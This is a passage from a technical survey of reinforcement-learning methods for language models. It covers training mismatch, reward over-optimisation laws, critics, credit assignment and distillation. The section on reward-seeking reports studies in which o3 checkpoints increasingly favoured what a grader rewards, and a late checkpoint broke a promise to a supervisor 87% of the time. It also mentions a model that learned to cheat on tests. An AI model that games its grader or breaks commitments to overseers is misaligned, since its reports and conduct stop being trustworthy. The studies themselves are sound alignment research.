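| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |
| GSPO instead of GRPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |

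Reinforcement learning gained about three to five times as much with the best repair as with none. The order of the leading methods is less certain. Yu and colleagues' setting of $\lambda = 2.3$ scored best of those they tried on the first model and the same benchmarks. The other positive values scored between 32.5 and 34.1, slightly below IcePop.

Small changes to the repair could sharply lower a model's score. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 affected only about 4% of tokens, but the first model's average fell to 8.9%, far below its score before training. When the researchers added a lower limit to their own method, the average fell to 6.0%.

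FP16 barely helped in these tests, which seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' results. One reason may be that finer rounding makes the two programs less likely to choose different experts, but they still can. Another is that none of the uncorrected runs in the table ended below its starting score, so there was no collapse for FP16 to prevent.

The VeXact experiments test the corrections more strictly, because they include both a failing run and an exact one. Capping each token's ratio and discarding any answer whose total mismatch was too large came close to matching VeXact. Good corrections can therefore recover most of the lost performance, at least for a small model on mathematics. But the researchers had an exact run to compare with, and a team without one has to choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

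Much less evidence supports learning-rate schedules. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method that lowers the learning rate when signs of instability appear. Smaller updates should limit the damage from each faulty step, but they also slow learning and do not remove the mismatch.

### Is this engineering or a different algorithm?

Many of these repairs change the algorithm itself. A cap on the importance ratio changes the update formula, and so does μ-GRPO's filter. Engstrom and colleagues called their nine features "code-level optimizations" but acknowledged that these deliberately change how the algorithm works, unlike a choice between two software libraries.

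Some researchers treat advantage normalisation as engineering, and others treat it as part of the algorithm. Huang and colleagues list it as an implementation detail, and Xu and colleagues present it as one of three keys to tuning PPO. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation is part of the algorithm's definition, and in REINFORCE++ normalisation across the batch is the main innovation. A team that adds normalisation to PPO and gets better results could therefore credit either engineering or the algorithm, depending on which classification it follows.

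A more useful way to separate engineering from algorithms is to ask whether a change would still matter on a computer that never rounded numbers and generated text instantly. FP16, 32-bit output layers and exact-match generators would make no difference. Neither would corrections for mismatch, because the training and generation programs would always give the same probabilities. These all address an engineering problem, even when they take the form of an algorithm. Normalised advantages, larger batches and a moving reference model would still matter. By this test, the studies of PPO's hidden features are evidence that algorithms matter a great deal, but that an algorithm's name often doesn't indicate the important parts and the paper sometimes omits them.

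Liang and colleagues raise a problem that is hard to place on either side. Training improves the policy as the trainer computes it, but the policy that generates answers is the one people use. Write $J$ for expected reward. The improvement that counts is then

$$J_{\text{gen}}^{\text{new}} - J_{\text{gen}}^{\text{old}} = \big(J_{\text{gen}}^{\text{new}} - J_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}\big) + \big(J_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}} - J_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}\big) + \big(J_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}} - J_{\text{gen}}^{\text{old}}\big)$$

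Suppose an update raises the accuracy of the trainer's version of the policy from 60.5% to 61.5%, while the generator's version slips from 60.0% to 59.8%. The three terms are −1.7 for the gap after the update, +1.0 for the trainer's gain and +0.5 for the gap before the update, which add up to the generator's loss of 0.2 points. The mismatch comes from the software, and Liang and colleagues address it by changing the algorithm's objective. They estimate the gap after each update and restore the previous weights if the generator appears to have fallen too far behind. In tests with 8-bit generation, which increases the mismatch, their method had the best average results on two small Qwen models.

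Developers introduced GSPO and the stricter clipping in Kimi K2.5 partly because training was unstable. Yet in the VeXact run, a mixture-of-experts model trained stably with REINFORCE, without clipping or a critic. Some of the techniques developers have added since 2024 may therefore be compensating for problems in their software. The experiment can't show how many, because the researchers did not train the same model with GRPO or GSPO on the exact-match generator.

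## The view that the reward and the data set the limit

Even if the generator and the trainer agree perfectly, training can only improve what the reward measures. Lambert considers data the largest factor in the success of this kind of training, and notes that developers can tune many of the algorithms for a given task. If he is right, a better optimiser mostly exploits the reward's flaws sooner, and a laboratory gains more by improving its comparisons, graders and tasks. DeepSeek's record fits this view. It kept GRPO from DeepSeek-V2 to V4, but replaced learned reward models with checks and a model that grades against rubrics.

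In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), researchers at Ai2 tried to quantify the claim for preference training by separately varying the preference data, algorithm, reward model and training prompts. Better preference data brought the largest gains, up to 8% on instruction following and truthfulness. The choice of algorithm came second, with PPO ahead of DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. A larger reward model added up to 5% in mathematics but little elsewhere, and extra prompts for the PPO stage mattered least.

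These figures are best cases, so they depend on which alternatives the researchers tried. Including a few poor datasets is enough to make the choice of data look important. The algorithm's second place is also ambiguous, because only PPO trains on fresh answers, so part of PPO's lead may come from a difference in data. Still, the ranking counts against the view that the reward model sets the limit, because outside mathematics, improving the reward model made less difference than changing the algorithm.

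### Over-optimising a reward model

The stronger argument is that, as training continues, people eventually like a policy's answers less even though its score keeps rising, an effect called reward over-optimisation. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and OpenAI's early work on summaries had already shown the effect. Studying over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because each point measured needs new judgements.

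In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), three OpenAI researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model judged pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements. They then optimised answers against a proxy and treated the gold model's scores as the true measure of quality.

They compared two ways of optimising. Best-of-$n$ selection leaves the model alone, samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores fitted these curves:

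$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bo}n} - \beta_{\text{bo}n}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

In both curves, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

The square root arises because, if the starting model's scores follow a bell curve, raising their average by $m$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least $m^2/2$. The possible gain therefore grows in proportion to $d$. If the proxy and gold scores have a correlation of 0.7, the gold score gains 0.7 standard deviations for every one that the proxy score gains. In this idealised case the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. When it does fall, a likely reason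 is that the two scores become less correlated as the policy moves towards text unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

The table uses invented coefficients to show the shape of the curves ($\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, $\alpha = 0.33$ and $\beta = 0.1$ for reinforcement learning).

| KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-$n$ | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
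| 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| 100 | – | 1.00 |
| 400 | – | 0.61 |

As in the real experiments, reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Best-of-$n$ is also limited in practice by how many answers it must sample. Its KL divergence is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching 4 takes 148 answers to each prompt and reaching 16 would take 24 million. A policy gradient doesn't have this limit and can drift as far as the training run allows.

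KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The researchers found that the proxy score was a better one. Its relationship to the gold score was similar for both methods, so a given proxy score meant roughly the same real quality under each. This is the best single piece of evidence for the view, because picking the best of several samples and updating billions of parameters have almost nothing in common as procedures.

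The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. Under the formula, changing them might matter more than using a faster optimiser. In the invented example, raising $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning by a tenth lifts the peak by 39%, whereas an optimiser that follows the same curve more quickly doesn't lift it at all. A larger policy started from a better level and gained less from training, but it didn't avoid the problem. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was very similar, and its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence.

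### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and its relatives over-optimise too, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. The limited set of comparisons is probably why both DPO and reinforcement learning over-optimise.

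The 2022 curves accounted for the amount of preference data only through their fitted coefficients. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, made it an explicit variable in the scaling law. They derived an upper bound on performance from an information-theoretic model and proved that a constructed procedure can reach it. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied the comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results with both best-of-$n$ and policy tilting, the exponential reweighting that Kimi's squared objective is meant to produce.

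That extends the 2022 result to much larger models and strengthens the case that the data set the limit. It is weaker evidence about algorithms, because practical ones only approximate the ideal tilted policy, and two with the same target could deviate from it in different ways.

All of this work also assumes a fixed set of comparisons. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers would move the peak, and Moonshot does something similar by continually updating K2's judge during training. A laboratory that has reached the peak can improve its model further this way without changing the optimiser.

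### What a high score can hide

A reward can also score every training answer correctly and still train a model to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose one model writes good code because users want it and another because its grader rewards it. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both models get the same scores, and no algorithm that uses only the scores can favour the first.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and style guides, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies write in the style that their documents attribute to the grader, the model is reward-seeking, meaning its behaviour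 depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

Describing only the grader's preference had not worked, because models inferred that users wanted the same thing. To test the contrastive version, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

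They then applied it to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In one test, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to finish a task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests was also more sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes than the original, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33.

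These results concern coding, mostly with a grader of the kind that supplies verifiable rewards, and Højmark and colleagues expect a model trained on human preferences to be more sensitive to the grader in conversation. The results also come from a single o3 run, so they can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the tasks, the grader or the amount of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after its training on verifiable rewards and did not find the effect. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 with a modified GRPO, but o3 and Olmo 3 differ in almost everything else as well, so the comparison doesn't show that the algorithm made the difference.

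### How traits spread

Two recent pieces of work offer a more general account. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework that splits the change in a trait during training into the pressures that cause it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists devised to describe evolution. In its simplest form it takes one line to derive. Let $T(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ has a trait and 0 if not, and let $w(y)$ be the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. The average of $w$ is 1, so

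$$\bar{T}_{\text{new}} - \bar{T}_{\text{old}} = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\big(w(y) - 1\big)\,T(y) = \text{Cov}(w, T)$$

A trait spreads if the answers that have it tend to become more likely, whether or not the trait raised their scores. Take four equally likely answers with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and suppose the first and third end with an offer of further help that does not affect their scores. One exact tilting step with $\tau = 1$ raises the share of answers with that ending from 50% to 58%.

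*Trait Hitchhiking* tested this with GRPO on a small artificial policy, where the reward depended only on the quality of an action. Traits that correlated with quality became more common, those with a negative correlation became rarer, and the equation tracked the changes closely. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

The equation holds for any algorithm, but $w$ depends on the algorithm as well as the reward. In the earlier example of coverage collapse, an exact tilting step made the best answer more likely and a REINFORCE step made it less likely. If only that answer has a given trait, the two updates change the trait's frequency in opposite directions, even though the rewards are the same and the trait correlates positively with them.

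The conclusions of this research depend on the algorithm to different degrees. Apollo Research checked its framework on several training pipelines, which suggests that the accounting is general, but the rate at which a particular trait spreads may differ between pipelines. Its prediction that more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, is mainly about tasks. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes. No one has yet established that boundary in a real training run.

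Changing the reward can also improve behaviour. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits improved aligned behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

### Where the optimiser still matters

A result from the 2022 experiments complicates this view. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence from the starting model, but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The penalty therefore made the proxy score more misleading, so the reward model alone doesn't determine how the proxy score relates to real quality.

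Policy-gradient algorithms might also differ from one another in how much they exploit a reward model. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which RLOO does not, and this can amplify a reward model's errors. GRPO also drifted less than supervised fine-tuning in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests with checked answers. Neither example shows that one policy gradient exploits a reward model less than another. Showing that would require comparing them at equal proxy scores, with people or a gold model judging the answers. The studies of over-optimisation described here compared best-of-$n$ with PPO or with an idealised tilt.

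The limit also doesn't constrain a laboratory that stops training well before the peak, as a cautious one should. Such a laboratory would still save money with an algorithm that reached the same point in half the time. The view explains why a better optimiser might not produce a better model, but not why laboratories would turn down a cheaper way to produce the same one.

### When tasks run short

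When the check is sound, a stronger optimiser should stay useful for longer, and the limit becomes the supply of tasks the policy can still learn from. For example, *LegoEnv* (2026) used GRPO to train the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 as a tool-using agent on 1,516 of its environments, each a simulated workplace with a program that verifies the result. The pass rate on test tasks started at 37.6%, rose to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 steps and stayed in that range. The initial improvement wasn't statistically significant. Meanwhile, the training reward kept rising as the policy went on learning the particular environments.

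This looks like over-optimisation but has a different cause. The checks may have been correct on every training task, even though the policy learned things that didn't carry over. The obvious remedy would be more tasks, or more varied ones. But the experiment used only one algorithm, so we can't tell whether another would have learned more from the same 1,516 tasks.

Omissions from the training tasks matter as well. In the same project, supervised training lowered two weaker models' scores by five to eight points on a test of whether a model recognises that no available tool fits the request. Every training request had called for at least one change to the data, so the training included no case where declining was correct. Policy-gradient training on the same tasks would not have rewarded declining either.

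However, the supply of useful tasks depends partly on the algorithm. The training set included 220 environments that a teacher model had failed in all eight attempts. If a policy succeeds at such a task once in a hundred tries, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. GRPO learns nothing from a group without a success, so an algorithm that could learn from promising failures would learn more from the same environments.

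## The view that value functions and finer credit assignment still pay

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and it credits every token of a successful attempt equally, including a wrong turn that the model later corrected. Researchers who still favour value functions think both waste expensive data, and the waste grows with the length of the answer. They accept that value functions, also called critics, did badly in early work on long reasoning, but they blame the training methods.

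A rough calculation shows how much information a single score loses. Suppose that at one point in a long solution the policy picks equally often between two approaches, one leading to a right answer 51% of the time and the other 49%. With only final scores, it takes about 2,500 answers before the difference between the two averages is as large as its standard error, because the result also depends on everything else in the solution. A perfect critic's value estimates would differ by two percentage points right after the choice, and a long solution contains many such choices.

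Almost all the evidence on this view comes from training on verifiable rewards.

### Credit within one answer

Suppose an answer contains a mistake, corrects it and ends up correct (reward 1). An accurate critic predicts 0.8 before the mistake, 0.3 after it and 0.9 after the correction. The table gives each step's advantage under generalised advantage estimation, whose parameter $\lambda$ sets how much an estimate relies on the final reward rather than the critic's next predictions.

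| Method | Mistake | Correction | Last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group average of 0.8 as baseline | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 1$ | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 0$ | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

Only the last row penalises the mistake. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic is just a baseline, and the update from this answer makes the mistake more likely. Averaging over many answers corrects this, because seven in ten answers that make the same mistake fail and give −0.8, which brings the average to −0.5. Getting the right sign from a single answer requires a lower $\lambda$, and the update then depends on how accurate the critic's forecasts are.

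The example is also relevant to Moonshot's worry that a perfect critic would discourage useful mistakes. Even at $\lambda = 0$, the correction receives more credit than the mistake loses, so the policy still learns to recover.

### Why PPO failed on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) traced the failure to two faults in the critic's training. "CoT" is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

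One is that the reward decays with distance. At the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, a reward 1,000 tokens away is weighted by $0.95^{1000}$, or about 5 in $10^{23}$. This harms the critic as well as the policy, because PPO normally computes the critic's training targets with the same $\lambda$. Early in a long answer, the target consists almost entirely of the critic's own predictions for the next few dozen tokens, so the final score does little to correct them if they are wrong.

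The other fault is that developers often initialise the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has a 60% chance of being right at every point, but the critic's forecast climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.6. Each token then appears to add 0.0005, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ these small gains add up to an advantage of about 0.01. If the answer proves wrong, the final score of 0 outweighs that gain only in about the last 80 tokens, so the other 920 have a positive advantage before any normalisation.

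Yuan and colleagues' remedy is value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). Before reinforcement learning starts, they generate answers with a fixed policy and train the critic to predict the actual final scores. During reinforcement learning, they set $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, so that the critic learns from the actual result at every position, and use a lower $\lambda$ for the policy to limit noise. VC-PPO did much better than ordinary PPO on AIME problems, and removing either change made performance worse.

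### VAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero

ByteDance developed the method further in *VAPO* (2025). With a fixed $\lambda$, the estimate looks the same distance ahead in every answer, so VAPO adjusts it to the answer's length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\, l}$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. In both cases, the estimate's lookahead is roughly 5% of the answer's length. The final score has a direct weight of only about two in a billion at the first token, so VAPO depends heavily on its critic for the early part of an answer, which makes it a real test of whether a critic can assign credit.

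VAPO also borrows DAPO's raised clipping limit and equal weighting of tokens, and adds a loss that trains the model to imitate correct answers. ByteDance trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used for DAPO, scored its answers with a checker, and then removed one feature of VAPO at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
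| VAPO without a separate $\lambda$ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without the length adjustment | 45 |
| VAPO without the raised clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without group sampling | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| DAPO, no critic | 50 |

This is the best published result for the dissenting view. The same company developed both methods, so it had no obvious reason to run DAPO badly. VAPO reached DAPO's score in about 60% of the steps. If the critic lengthens each step by 20%, as in the earlier example where generation takes 80% of the time, VAPO still reaches that score in about 28% less time.

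The ablations also help explain why other laboratories gave up critics. A team that skipped the pretraining stage would have seen a score of 11 and reasonably concluded that critics don't work. VAPO still needs repeated sampling. It generates 16 answers to each prompt, and its score falls by five points without them.

The ten-point lead over DAPO is less clear evidence about critics, because VAPO's imitation loss accounts for about six points and doesn't involve the critic. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so ten points is a difference of three problems.

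*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, used ordinary PPO with $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set to 1, a checker and no KL penalty. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model as DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment, it scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 against DeepSeek's 47.0%, in a tenth of the training steps. The two runs used different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the algorithms, but the result shows that PPO can work on long reasoning without VC-PPO's remedies. At $\lambda = 1$ the reward doesn't decay, and a badly initialised critic adds noise but no bias.

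The researchers also found that the critic had learned to give low values to repetitive text, so tokens that began a repetition got less credit than others. That is useful, but it falls well short of telling a good proof step from a bad one.

### Values without a separate critic

In *VinePPO* (2024), Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well trained value networks rank alternative next steps in mathematical solutions, and found that they did barely better than chance. So they replaced the value network with sampling. VinePPO generates several continuations from each step of an answer and uses their average score as that step's value. This applies TRPO's older "vine" idea to text.

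VinePPO surpassed PPO with up to nine times fewer updates and up to three times less computing time, on school and competition mathematics with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Better credit assignment therefore saved more computing time than it used, at least compared with PPO and on fairly short solutions. The extra computation grows quickly with solution length. For a 20-step solution, sampling nine continuations from each step adds 180 partial answers.

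The policy network itself can also serve as a value function. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) treats the model's logits, the raw scores it computes for each token, as Q-values like those in a deep Q-network. Adding up the errors in the Bellman equation over a whole answer cancels all the intermediate values, and training minimises the square of what remains:

$$\Big( V_\theta(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - r(x,y) \Big)^2$$

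$V_\theta(x)$ comes from the logits at the first token. The method needs only one answer per prompt and uses no critic, importance ratio or clipping. It can learn from old data, and it beat PPO and GRPO on mathematics benchmarks.

However, the formula is nearly the same as Kimi k1.5's squared objective, except that it uses a value computed by the model instead of the group's average score. Although the method descends from Q-learning, it applies the same error to every token in an answer and so spreads credit evenly.

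### Tasks with many turns

The case for critics should be strongest for agents, which act, read the result and act again. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this setting as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the true state. The case for treating fine-tuning as an easier problem relies on deterministic transitions, but transitions are not deterministic here because a search engine or another program supplies some of the text.

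The score then partly reflects luck. Suppose an agent's first search returns a useful page half the time. The agent succeeds 90% of the time with the page and 10% without it, so a large group averages 0.5. If the search returns a bad page and the agent fails, every later action receives −0.5, although failure was already 90% likely. A critic that took the page as input would give −0.1. In this example, a baseline that accounts for the page removes 64% of the variance in the signal for later actions.

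Groups of attempts are also awkward to collect, because no update on a task can start until the slowest attempt has finished. The policy learns from every attempt, but an attempt might take an hour and need its own copy of a software project. VinePPO's solution is also harder to apply when an attempt includes actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, than when it only produces text that a program can reload.

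Several methods assign credit by turn (one action and the response to it) instead of by token. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng and colleagues (2025) find states that different attempts have in common, such as the same page of a shop, and compare the results of the actions taken there. This adds a second set of advantages to GRPO's without a critic or extra rollouts. It improved on GRPO by more than 12 percentage points on simulated household tasks and 9 on simulated shopping. The gain depends on states recurring, which they do in a small simulated world, but two agents working on a large program may never reach exactly the same state.

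In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) rewarded a search agent separately for its tool call. Their agent always used the tool successfully and gave exactly the right answer half the time, while agents trained with ordinary methods stopped calling the tool and were exactly right only 20–30% of the time. Part of that gain must come from the extra reward, which gave the agent information that the final score did not contain.

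*Turn-PPO* (2025) keeps a learned critic but applies it to whole turns instead of individual tokens. In a task of 50 turns with 500 tokens each, applying a $\lambda$ of 0.95 per turn gives the final reward a weight of 8% at the start, while applying it per token reduces that weight to practically zero. In tests on simulated shopping and the puzzle game Sokoban, PPO was more robust than GRPO.

### The Search-R1 comparison

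By contrast, Xu, Lu and colleagues found in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (February 2026) that REINFORCE had higher overall accuracy than PPO or GRPO with both Qwen models they trained, which had 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used Search-R1, a system that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia, rewarded only exact matches with the right answer, and tested on seven sets of questions. GRPO often collapsed during training, while REINFORCE and PPO were stable.

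However, the published averages for the 7-billion-parameter model exaggerate the gap. PPO's figure is the plain average of the seven test sets. The figure for each of the other two algorithms is the midpoint between its average on single-search questions and its average on multi-search questions, which gives a higher number. The table adds plain averages for all three algorithms, calculated from the individual results.

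| Algorithm | 7B, as published (%) | 7B, plain average (%) | 3B, plain average (%) | Searches per question, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | 43.7 | 42.5 | 32.8 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 42.2 | 32.0 | 1.44 |
| PPO | 42.2 | 42.2 | 29.7 | 1.97 |

On the larger model, the three algorithms perform almost equally, and other choices mattered more. In tests that all used PPO, dropping the instruction to reason before each search raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 40.3% to 42.2%. Rewarding partial overlap with the right answer lowered it to 39.1%, because the policy learned to avoid answering. Small penalties for skipping the search or the answer brought it up to 42.9%.

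On the larger model, REINFORCE matched PPO's accuracy with about a third fewer searches. The model trained with REINFORCE searched more on questions that needed it, while the one trained with PPO searched about twice regardless of the question. On the smaller model, REINFORCE led PPO by three points, and training with any of the algorithms ended in one search per question.

Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's behaviour to a biased critic that failed to penalise redundant searches. That is possible, but the original Search-R1 set $\lambda$ to 1. If the new study kept that setting, errors in the critic would add noise, not bias. The reward is a simpler possible explanation, since an exact-match reward doesn't penalise searches at all.

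They attribute GRPO's collapse to varied attempts making the group average a noisy baseline, but it could also have another cause. As they describe it, REINFORCE used no baseline, so with rewards of 1 and 0 it learned only from successes. GRPO also makes failed answers less likely, and Tian and colleagues traced a collapse in their own GRPO runs to such updates.

This study gives some reason to doubt the dissenting view but does not refute it. An ordinary critic brought no benefit on a task with tools. But an agent that makes one or two searches and writes a two- or three-word answer hardly has a long-horizon problem, and the study did not test VC-PPO's remedies.

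### On-policy distillation, step by step

On-policy distillation offers detailed feedback without a critic. One round of training, with a student model and a teacher model, goes like this:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the same text and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point. It writes nothing itself.
3. The trainer compares the two models' probabilities at every token.
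4. The update makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely in the opposite case.

The student minimises the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$, over text that it generates. A version that takes less compute replaces the advantage in a policy gradient with $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_\theta)$ for the sampled token.

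| Token | Student | Teacher | Log-ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.85 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the student samples A, the sampled-token version receives the information that A is too likely, but not that B is the better choice. The full-vocabulary version uses all three rows every time. On average the two versions give the same update at that token, but sampling adds noise.

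An exact result connects this signal to credit assignment. If $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, then for any token $y_t$ after text $s_t$

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|s_t)} = Q^*(s_t,y_t) - V^*(s_t)$$

where the values on the right include the cost of later divergence. The right-hand side is an advantage. A model that has been through successful reinforcement learning therefore holds an estimate of each token's worth, in the difference between its probabilities and those of the model it started from. Real specialists are not perfectly trained, so the estimate is only approximate. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that uses almost this quantity, comparing each specialist teacher with its base model instead of with the student.

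Distillation can take very little compute when a good teacher exists. Alibaba reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 processor-hours, while on-policy distillation from a larger model raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. The 1,800 processor-hours exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

### Merging specialists

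DeepSeek and Moonshot use distillation for a different purpose, to merge their specialists. Training a single model on everything at once is the obvious alternative, but areas compete. KMed-31B's developers tried it and found the balance hard to get right. *DeepSeek V4* likewise says that distillation avoids the loss of performance common with mixed reinforcement learning and with averaging the specialists' weights. It gives the objective as

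$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. In practice the student learns from whichever specialist suits the task, such as the mathematics model on a mathematics problem.

The full-vocabulary version DeepSeek chose creates a storage problem. Its vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so storing every teacher probability for a million-token output would take about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. DeepSeek instead stores the teacher's last internal state for each token and recomputes the probabilities when training needs them. If that state held 7,000 numbers, the total would be 14 gigabytes. DeepSeek also sorts the batch by teacher, so only one teacher's output layer has to be in memory at a time. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026)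 describes a compromise in existing software, which is to compare only the most likely tokens.

According to a technical summary of *Kimi K3*, Moonshot caps the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's for each sampled token. Without the cap, the log-ratio has no limit, and a token with a probability of 0.5 under the student and 0.0001 under the teacher would have a log-ratio of −8.5.

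Other developers have also made distillation work using only the sampled token's probability. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists this way, with the checkers switched off. It used one answer per prompt, since the teacher's probabilities make a group average unnecessary. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that a student trained this way matched or beat the strongest teacher in most areas. MiMo's trainer also discards tokens to which the generating and training software assign very different probabilities, so DeepSeek's instability may have come partly from that mismatch.

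The claim that mixed reinforcement learning works worse has a counterexample. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) compared distillation and mixed reinforcement learning on four kinds of reasoning puzzle, using 4-billion-parameter specialists. Distillation quickly came close to the specialists' average of 44.7 and then stalled. Mixed reinforcement learning improved more slowly but ended at 47.7. A combined method, which follows the checker's signal but strengthens the part of it that points in the teacher's direction, reached 58.8. Four small puzzles cover much less than DeepSeek's ten or more areas, but the result suggests that distillation improves faster than mixed reinforcement learning but levels off at a lower score.

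### What a teacher can't supply

A teacher may prefer tokens that don't help the student, for example by choosing an elegant substitution that only the teacher can carry through. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each of the teacher's tokens by its advantage for the student, meaning how much the student's chance of success changes if it takes that token and then continues alone. The method estimates this advantage from the student's ordinary answers and final scores, without a critic.

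They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a larger teacher. Ordinary distillation improved quickly and then levelled off, while GRPO improved more slowly. The weighted method improved quickly and kept improving, and it beat the other methods by 2.4 points on AIME 2024. On programming, ordinary distillation hardly improved the reward on held-out problems, while the weighted method stayed above GRPO. The estimate is right on average, but its information about success still comes from one score per answer, so much of the noise a critic is meant to remove remains.

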